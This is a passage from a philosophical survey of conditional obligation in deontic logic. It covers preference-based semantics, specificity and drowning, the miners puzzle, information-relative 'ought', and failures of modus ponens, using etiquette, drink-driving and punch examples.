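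The truth condition combines the two rankings. O(B/A) is true when there is a world v among the most normal worlds where A and B both hold, and no world among the most normal worlds where A holds and B fails is at least as good as v. If the normality list is empty, all worlds are equally normal, and the result is the conditional version of Goble's logic P.

For the three rules of etiquette, we get the conclusions we wanted:

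- **O(not-f) is true.** In the most normal worlds where you use your fingers, there is no asparagus, so you break the rule against fingers. In the most normal worlds where you don't use them, you can keep all the rules.
- **O(not-s) is false.** In one of the most normal worlds with asparagus, you use your fingers and your napkin. Nothing counts against that world, so it is at least as good as any without asparagus.
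- **O(n/s) is true and O(not-f/s) is false.** Nothing overrides the napkin rule, but the asparagus rule overrides the one against fingers.

The most normal worlds in which you are at the restaurant all contain asparagus, so the system implies that if you are at the restaurant, you ought to eat with your fingers. This is a sensible prediction of what you will have to do, but it is premature as a duty because you haven't seen your plate yet. If we add that there is no asparagus, the duty not to use your fingers returns.

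### What carries over

The logic is ordinary for any given pair of rankings, but it becomes nonmonotonic when the rankings come from the lists. A conclusion follows if it is true in every model whose rankings come from the lists and in which the fixed facts hold. Adding a rule changes the rankings, so a conclusion that followed before may no longer follow. This is why the child loses her first conclusion about asparagus when she learns the asparagus rule.

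The main guarantees, with proofs in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, are these:

- **Strengthening:** if O(B/A) is on the list, no listed rule overrides it, and A, B and C can all be true together, then O(B/A and C) follows.
- **Inclusion:** under the same conditions, but without C, O(B/A) itself follows. A listed statement of what is normal also follows, provided that the normality list is coherent and the statement could be false.
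- **No drowning:** a listed O(B/A) that some rule overrides still follows if the normality list says that the antecedent of every overriding rule is normally false. A and B must also be possible together, and the most normal worlds must not all comply with the rule anyway.

Strengthening is easy to prove. Any world where A and C hold but B fails violates O(B/A), and the violation counts because nothing overrides the rule. A world where A, B and C all hold doesn't violate it. So no world of the first kind is at least as good as one of the second, however normal either is. Unlike the proof of rational monotony, this proof doesn't need to assume that C is permitted.

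The protection against drowning is weaker, because it relies on exceptions being unusual. In a family that eats pizza every other night, the statement that people normally don't eat pizza is false. Without that statement, O(not-f) is false again, as on Delgrande's ranking, even though the family still has its rule against eating with one's fingers. Whether a general rule is still in force doesn't seem to depend on how often exceptions occur.

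Parent also proves a link with constrained input/output logic, which reasons from the rules themselves and keeps the maximal sets of them whose output is consistent. The result holds when there are no normality rules and every consistent combination of sentence letters has a world. We rewrite each obligation so that its antecedent excludes the cases where another rule overrides it, so "Don't use your fingers" becomes "if there is no asparagus, don't use your fingers". A violation counts in a world exactly when the rewritten rule, read as a material conditional, is false there. The best A-worlds are therefore those that satisfy a maximal set of these conditionals, and B holds in all of them exactly when the cautious version of input/output logic makes B obligatory given A. Delgrande had proved a similar equivalence and used it to make the ranking easier to compute.

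Only half of this holds for Parent's own truth condition. If the antecedent is possible, whatever the cautious version makes obligatory is also obligatory on the rankings. The converse fails when duties conflict, because the rankings can then support both duties while the cautious version supports neither.

The link also shows that the system inherits some problems of the material conditional. Delgrande discusses the rule "if the sun is shining, put on sunglasses". Given that you aren't wearing any, the best outcome is that the sun isn't shining, since otherwise you would be breaking the rule. Delgrande accepts this as a claim about outcomes but says it makes no sense as an obligation. In Parent's system it is an obligation, because among the worlds where you aren't wearing sunglasses, every sunny one breaks the rule and some cloudy one breaks nothing. Separating exceptions from fallback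 rules doesn't help, because there is only one rule.

### The drinker and the emergency

The guest has been drinking when her friend collapses. Neither of her rules, O(not-d/a) and O(d/h), overrides the other, because neither antecedent implies the other. Driving and not driving are therefore still not comparable, as they were when we ranked worlds by compliance alone.

Neither Delgrande's account nor Parent's determines what she should do. Delgrande's permits her to do either. In Parent's system, strengthening applies to both rules, so she has both duties, as she did in Goble's logic P.

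The problem of the prohibited exception also returns. Every world with both alcohol and an emergency breaks one of the rules, so both approaches imply that the two ought not to occur together. In the office with two rules about ties, they still imply that if it is Friday, it ought not to be the first of the month. Delgrande's method removes the prohibition on asparagus only because one rule overrides the other.

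Suppose the host now adds a rule that if a guest has had alcohol and there is an emergency, the guest ought to drive. This rule overrides the alcohol rule, so the odd prohibition disappears. But the host could just as well have added the opposite rule, which would override the emergency rule. We follow whichever rule the host writes for such cases because it is more specific, but specificity doesn't determine which rule the host should write. The new rule can also drown the alcohol rule, unless the host adds that guests don't normally drink on evenings with an emergency.

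Letting the more specific rule win can even be wrong when different people make the rules. Suppose your mother says you shouldn't drive if you drink anything, and an acquaintance says you should drive if you have been drinking and it is raining. The acquaintance's rule meets all three conditions of Parent's test, so under that test it overrides your mother's. A more specific rule is good evidence of an exception when one person made both rules and presumably remembered the general one, but poor evidence when the rules come from people with different authority. Parent names priorities among obligations as the main extension still to be worked out.

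Delgrande does suggest two ways to add them. The first gives each rule a number and adds up the numbers of the violated rules. If insulting the host's wine counts for 4, and eating with your hands and leaving your napkin off your lap count for 1 each, it is better to commit both of the smaller lapses than to insult the wine. But enough small lapses would outweigh the insult. The second sorts rules into ranks, so that no number of lapses at a lower rank outweighs one at a higher rank. Under this method, no amount of bad table manners is as bad as killing someone. The two can be combined, with ranks for matters of life and death and numbers within each rank.

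With either method, the guest ought to drive if the emergency rule has the greater weight. But then she ought to drive no matter how drunk she is or how minor her friend's injury is, because the rule's weight doesn't change with the situation. The host could write separate rules for one glass and for five, or for a sprained ankle and for a heart attack, but would then have to judge each combination in advance.

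The designated driver's position is harder still if she drinks and her friend then collapses. She has broken one duty, a fallback rule forbids her to drive, and the emergency rule requires her to drive. Van Berkel and Straßer (2025), in *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts*, observe that most formal systems don't model how different types of conflict interact. Their calculus covers contrary-to-duty cases, specificity and dilemmas together. It represents each conflict as an attack by one argument on another, so people can reason about the conflicts as well as the resulting duties.

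## Does a conditional "ought" depend on what you know?

In systems that restrict factual detachment, a conditional obligation takes effect once its antecedent is settled. But an antecedent can be settled without anyone knowing whether it is true. A guest who has drunk three cups of punch can't undo that, and if she doesn't know whether the punch contained alcohol, she doesn't know whether the alcohol rule applies to her.

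### Ten miners in two shafts

Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss a case that they take from Derek Parfit, who credits it to Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in shaft A or in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Flood water is on its way. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, but all the water will then go into the other. If they block neither, both shafts will half fill and the lowest miner will drown. The table shows how many miners survive:

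| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

It seems obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. It also seems true that they ought to block A if the miners are in A, and B if the miners are in B. But we can reason from cases:

1. The miners are in A or in B.
2. Suppose they are in A. Then the rescuers ought to block A, by modus ponens.
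3. Suppose they are in B. Then the rescuers ought to block B, by modus ponens.
4. So the rescuers ought to block A or they ought to block B.

This contradicts the judgment that they ought to block neither. A shorter argument uses only one of the conditionals. The rescuers ought to block neither shaft, so it is false that they ought to block A. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. So the miners are not in A, which is absurd because nobody can locate missing miners by this reasoning.

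Writing the conditionals with the two-place operator stops the derivation, because lines 2 and 3 rely on factual detachment, which fails on a ranking. But reasoning by cases is still valid. If the rescuers ought to block one shaft given that the miners are in A, and ought to block one given that the miners are in B, then they ought to block one given that the miners are in A or B, which the rescuers know.

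The wide-scope reading has the same problem. If the rescuers block A in every ideal world where the miners are in A, and block B in every ideal world where the miners are in B, then they block a shaft in every ideal world.

### The punch

Suppose the guest who drank the punch has promised a friend a lift. If she is unfit to drive, the friend will happily sleep on the host's sofa, but would feel let down if it turned out that she was sober. She could also pay for a taxi. The numbers are costs, so lower is better:

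| Option | The punch had alcohol | It had none |
|---|---|---|
| She drives her friend home | 100 | 0 |
| She calls off the lift | 0 | 20 |
| She pays for a taxi | 5 | 5 |

If the punch had alcohol, she ought to call off the lift, and if it had none, she ought to drive. The taxi is not the recommended option in either conditional.

To find the expected cost of an option, we multiply its cost in each case by the probability of that case and add the results. If the probability of alcohol is 50%, driving has an expected cost of 50, calling off the lift 10, and taking the taxi 5. The taxi has the lowest expected cost whenever the probability of alcohol is between 5% and 75%. So she ought to take it, although she knows that one of the other options would be better if the punch contained alcohol, and the other if it didn't.

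Ranking worlds by cost gives the wrong answer. She doesn't take a taxi in either of the two best worlds, which have a cost of 0, so the ranking implies that she ought not to take one.

In any case, the order of the worlds doesn't contain enough information to determine what she ought to do. Suppose the taxi costs 15 instead of 5. The order of the six worlds stays the same, but with even chances her best choice is now to call off the lift, at an expected cost of 10. Kolodny and MacFarlane cite Allan Gibbard for the general point and illustrate it with a driver approaching a blind intersection. The driver shouldn't speed through, even if the road is very probably clear. If the worst possible outcome were a splash from a mud puddle, speeding might be fine, though the outcomes would have the same order and probabilities.

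### Objective and subjective "ought"

Many philosophers think that "ought" has two senses. You objectively ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, and you subjectively ought to do whatever is best in light of what you know. On this view, the rescuers objectively ought to block the shaft with the miners in it, but subjectively ought to block neither shaft. The argument from cases is then valid for the objective "ought", and its conclusion is consistent with the claim that the rescuers subjectively ought to block neither.

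Using only one of the senses doesn't work as well. If "ought" is always objective, it is false that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. G. E. Moore defended the objective view by saying we can be justified in asserting that we ought to do what is probably best. But the rescuers know for certain that blocking neither is not best in light of all the facts.

If "ought" is always subjective and modus ponens is valid, at least one of the two conditionals is false. We could replace them with conditionals like "if we know that the miners are in A, we ought to block A", but "if" and "if we know" are not interchangeable. *Conditional preferences and practical conditionals* (Charlow 2014) gives the example "If my spouse is cheating, I won't find out". This can be reasonable to say, but it becomes absurd if we replace "if" with "if I know that".

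Kolodny and MacFarlane's main objection to having two senses of "ought" concerns advice. Suppose an adviser who knows that the miners are in A tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." The adviser seems to disagree with the rescuers, but if they are using "ought" in different senses, they don't disagree.

Two senses of "ought" may not be enough either. Another adviser doesn't know where the miners are, but knows that a clay wall in shaft A will collapse if both shafts stay open, so blocking A is the only option that guarantees nine survivors. This adviser also says, "You ought to block A." That "ought" isn't objective, since with all the facts the rescuers could save all ten by doing something else, and it doesn't depend on what the rescuers know. Frank Jackson called the result an "annoying profusion of oughts".

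A more flexible view is that "ought" has one meaning, and the context determines which information counts. Dowell (2025), in *Deontic Modal Expressions*, defends such a view and distinguishes several uses of "ought" sentences. For example, you are at a racetrack and know that Blue Blazer has usually beaten Exploder, so you conclude that you ought to bet on Blue Blazer. A bystander who knows that someone has drugged Blue Blazer says that you ought to bet on Exploder. The bystander is telling you what is advisable, while you are working out what to do with the information you have.

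Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that good advice can come from anyone, even physicists running an experiment in a neighbouring shaft. If the relevant information includes everything that any possible adviser knows, the rescuers can't tell what they ought to do. They propose instead that the truth of an "ought" claim depends on the information of whoever is assessing it. This explains the disagreement, but the rescuers' claim can then be true when they assess it and false when the adviser does.

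The objective sense also creates a problem for inheritance. If you objectively ought to block A or objectively ought to block B, then by inheritance you objectively ought to block a shaft. You can know this even though blocking one would be reckless, since you might block the wrong one and kill everyone. The blog post *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020) rejects inheritance for this reason. A defender of inheritance could reply, as with Ross's letter, that the conclusion is true but misleading.

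Carr (2016), in *Deontic Modals*, is sceptical of stipulating an objective and a subjective "ought". Philosophers can define technical terms as they like, but then they can't test claims about those terms by asking what sounds right in English.

### "If" as a restriction on worlds

The linguist Kratzer, who ranks worlds by compliance, takes "ought" to range over the best of the worlds compatible with certain circumstances. She treats an if-clause as restricting those worlds further, not "if" as a connective between two sentences. In Carr's example, nobody should abandon a dog, but if there are abandoned dogs, you should rescue one instead of buying a puppy. In the best worlds overall, no dog needs rescuing. The if-clause removes the worlds without abandoned dogs, and in the best of the remaining worlds, you rescue one.

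This gives "if A, it ought to be that B" the truth condition that O(B/A) has on a ranking, but builds it from separate meanings for "if" and "ought". Kolodny and MacFarlane think that any good account must keep the two meanings separate. It would be a remarkable coincidence if so many languages combined their words for "if" and "ought" to express a single operator. A single operator also can't represent Richmond Thomason's example, where only half of the consequent is about what ought to be: if John promised to stop smoking, either he ought to stop or someone will let him off the promise.

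However, Kratzer's account can't make all the sentences about the miners true in one context, because the if-clause restricts the worlds without changing their order. If the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, the worlds where they block neither must rank highest. In some of these worlds the miners are in A, and these still rank highest when we consider only worlds where the miners are in A. So it would be false that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A.

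Dowell and Kai von Fintel keep the account and argue that the context changes from one sentence to the next. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that all the sentences can occur naturally in a single episode of deliberation, and ask why the context should always change in just the right way. Others let the if-clause affect the order as well. Fabrizio Cariani, Magdalena Kaufmann and Stefan Kaufmann, for instance, add to the context a decision problem, which groups worlds by what the agent does in them. In *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, Caso (2026) also lets information determine both which possibilities count and how they are ordered.

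### Giving up modus ponens

Kolodny and MacFarlane evaluate each sentence relative to a possible world and a body of information. "She ought to do B" is true if she does B in all the worlds that are best relative to the information. To evaluate "if A, she ought to do B", we add A to the information and then check whether she ought to do B.

All three claims about the punch can now be true. Relative to what the guest knows, she ought to take a taxi. If we add that the punch had alcohol, she ought to call off the lift, and if we add that it had none, she ought to drive. But modus ponens fails, because it can be true that the punch had alcohol, and that if it did she ought to call off the lift, but not true relative to what she knows that she ought to call it off.

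Kolodny and MacFarlane support this with an example by Vann McGee that has nothing to do with obligation. In the 1980 US presidential election, the Republican Ronald Reagan's main rival was the Democrat Jimmy Carter. John Anderson, another Republican, had almost no chance. Before the election, it was true that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. A Republican did win. But it was false that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter would have won.

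They also show that modus ponens is safe in most ordinary reasoning. It never fails when we already know the antecedent, since adding it to our information changes nothing. Even when we don't, it usually works if the consequent doesn't depend on information. Suppose the miners have a jackhammer if they are in A and a blowtorch if they are in B. We can conclude that they have one or the other.

Willer (2012), in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, accepts most of this semantics but keeps modus ponens by changing what counts as a valid argument. We add each premise to the information we use to evaluate the conclusion. If we take it as a premise that the punch had alcohol, it follows that the guest ought to call off the lift. However, "she ought to take a taxi" no longer follows once we add this premise, even if it was a premise itself. The logic is therefore nonmonotonic, and reasoning by cases fails.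 Willer argues that if we evaluate conditionals by adding the antecedent to our information, we should treat the premises of an argument in the same way. This seems reasonable, but the disagreement doesn't affect what the guest should do before or after she finds out about the punch.

### Which ends can you act on?

Charlow (2011), in *What we know and what to do*, proves that giving up modus ponens doesn't solve the puzzle if we still accept Stability, the assumption that a world that is best in one set is also best in any smaller set that contains it. Stability sounds hard to deny. If the best restaurant in Manhattan is in SoHo, it must also be the best restaurant in SoHo. The proof that reasoning by cases is valid on a ranking also relied on Stability. Kolodny and MacFarlane reject Stability, but Charlow thinks they don't explain well enough why it fails.

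On Charlow's account, saving all ten miners is the best outcome whatever the rescuers know, but they can't always treat it as a reason to act. An end is actionable if, given your information, a particular available act is certain to achieve it. The rescuers can't be sure of saving all ten, but they can be sure of saving at least nine by leaving both shafts open. If they suppose that the miners are in A, saving all ten becomes actionable too.

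Charlow limits this to weaker words like "ought" and "should". Most of the people Charlow asked found it odd to say together that we must block A if the miners are in A, that we must block B if they are in B, and that we may block neither. The O of deontic logic is closer to "must", so a fixed ranking may suit O better than it suits English "ought".

The account seems too cautious in the punch example. Suppose the guest's ends are to keep the cost at zero, or failing that at no more than 5, and so on. The lowest cost she can guarantee is 5, by taking a taxi. The account would therefore favour the taxi even if the chance of alcohol were one in a thousand, even though driving would then have an expected cost of only 0.1.

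Ranking acts by expected value avoids this, but Schwarz finds another problem in *Should you rescue the miners?* If the miners are in A, you save all of them in the best worlds, so many accounts imply that if the miners are in A, you ought to save them all. Schwarz thinks this is false, and that you ought only to block A. In a similar example from Erik Carlson, opening a safe would prevent a tragedy, but you don't know that the combination is 448-961-5237. It sounds wrong to say that if this is the combination, you ought to open the safe. Schwarz concludes that you ought to do something only if you can knowingly choose to do it, given the information you actually have, without what the "if" adds. This is another reason to doubt inheritance, since blocking A would save everyone.

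### If you want a spouse

Sometimes you don't know what you want. Charlow's 2014 paper discusses conditionals of the form "if you want A, you should see to it that A". Suppose that it would be good for you to want a spouse, and that if you want one, you should have one. You don't know whether you want one, and marriage will make you miserable if you don't want one, so for now you shouldn't get married.

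Wide scope gives the wrong result here. You ought to want a spouse, and it ought to be that if you want one, you have one, so by axiom K you ought to have one. A fixed ranking leads to the same conclusion by deontic detachment. Narrow scope with modus ponens has a different problem. If you happen to want a spouse, it implies that you should get married, even though you don't know that you want one. Charlow compares this with advice about umbrellas. If it's sunny, you should leave your umbrella at home, but since you won't know whether it's sunny until you are outside, you should take it.

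These conditionals express preferences that depend on a supposition. Such a preference differs from wanting a conditional to be true, as Charlow shows with an example adapted from Paul Weirich. John wants a cookie, and wants milk if he has one. Because he doesn't know whether he will get a cookie, he has decided not to have milk. Without milk, the material conditional "if he has a cookie, he has milk" can be true only if he gets no cookie. He wants a cookie, so he doesn't want the conditional to be true. He still wants milk on the supposition that he gets a cookie.

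A conditional preference can differ from the preference you would have if you learned that the condition was true. John would love to be surprised by flowers blooming in Toronto in March, so supposing that they are in bloom, he wants to go. But if someone told him about them, there would be no surprise and the trip would be a nuisance.

Gillies's local preferences were meant to fit into a single ranking. Here the supposition can change the ranking by changing your goals. For example, if you want to go to Harlem, you should take the A-train, but it doesn't follow that you should take it if you also want to pick up a friend on the way. Strengthening the antecedent fails because of the extra goal, even if the trains are the same.

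### Meaning or rational choice?

The failure of modus ponens seems to concern meaning, since similar problems arise when nobody has a choice to make. Charlow (2022), in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, discusses Seth Yalcin's example of a bag of 100 marbles. Of the 40 big ones, 30 are red, and of the 60 small ones, 10 are red. Someone draws a marble and hides it. If it's big, it's probably red. It probably isn't red, since only 40 of the marbles are, but we can't conclude that it isn't big. Boylan, in *Miners and modals*, argues that the miners puzzle also arises for the "should" that expresses what is likely, and proposes a solution based on probability. Linguists and logicians therefore have to explain what "if" does to information, whatever the right theory of obligation is. The failure of wide scope for conditionals about wants also concerns meaning.

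Other parts of the problem belong to the theory of rational choice. In the same paper, Charlow considers a smoker who would prefer to smoke if they are going to get cancer, and also if they aren't. That would justify smoking only if their choice didn't affect whether they get cancer, but smoking makes cancer much more likely. Charlow thinks a theory of meaning can count both conditionals as true, and that decision theory should explain why the choice shouldn't be analyzed by treating cancer as independent of it. The punch example doesn't have this problem, because nothing the guest does now affects what was in the punch.

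How much risk the guest should accept is also a question about rational choice. With even chances and a taxi that costs 15, calling off the lift has the lowest expected cost, but the taxi has the best worst case, at 15 rather than 20. Two guests who both understand "ought" could still disagree about whether to take the taxi. Charlow (2018), in *Decision-theoretic relativity in deontic modality*, argues that the meaning of "ought" should be neutral between decision theories, though this neutrality is hard to build into a semantics.
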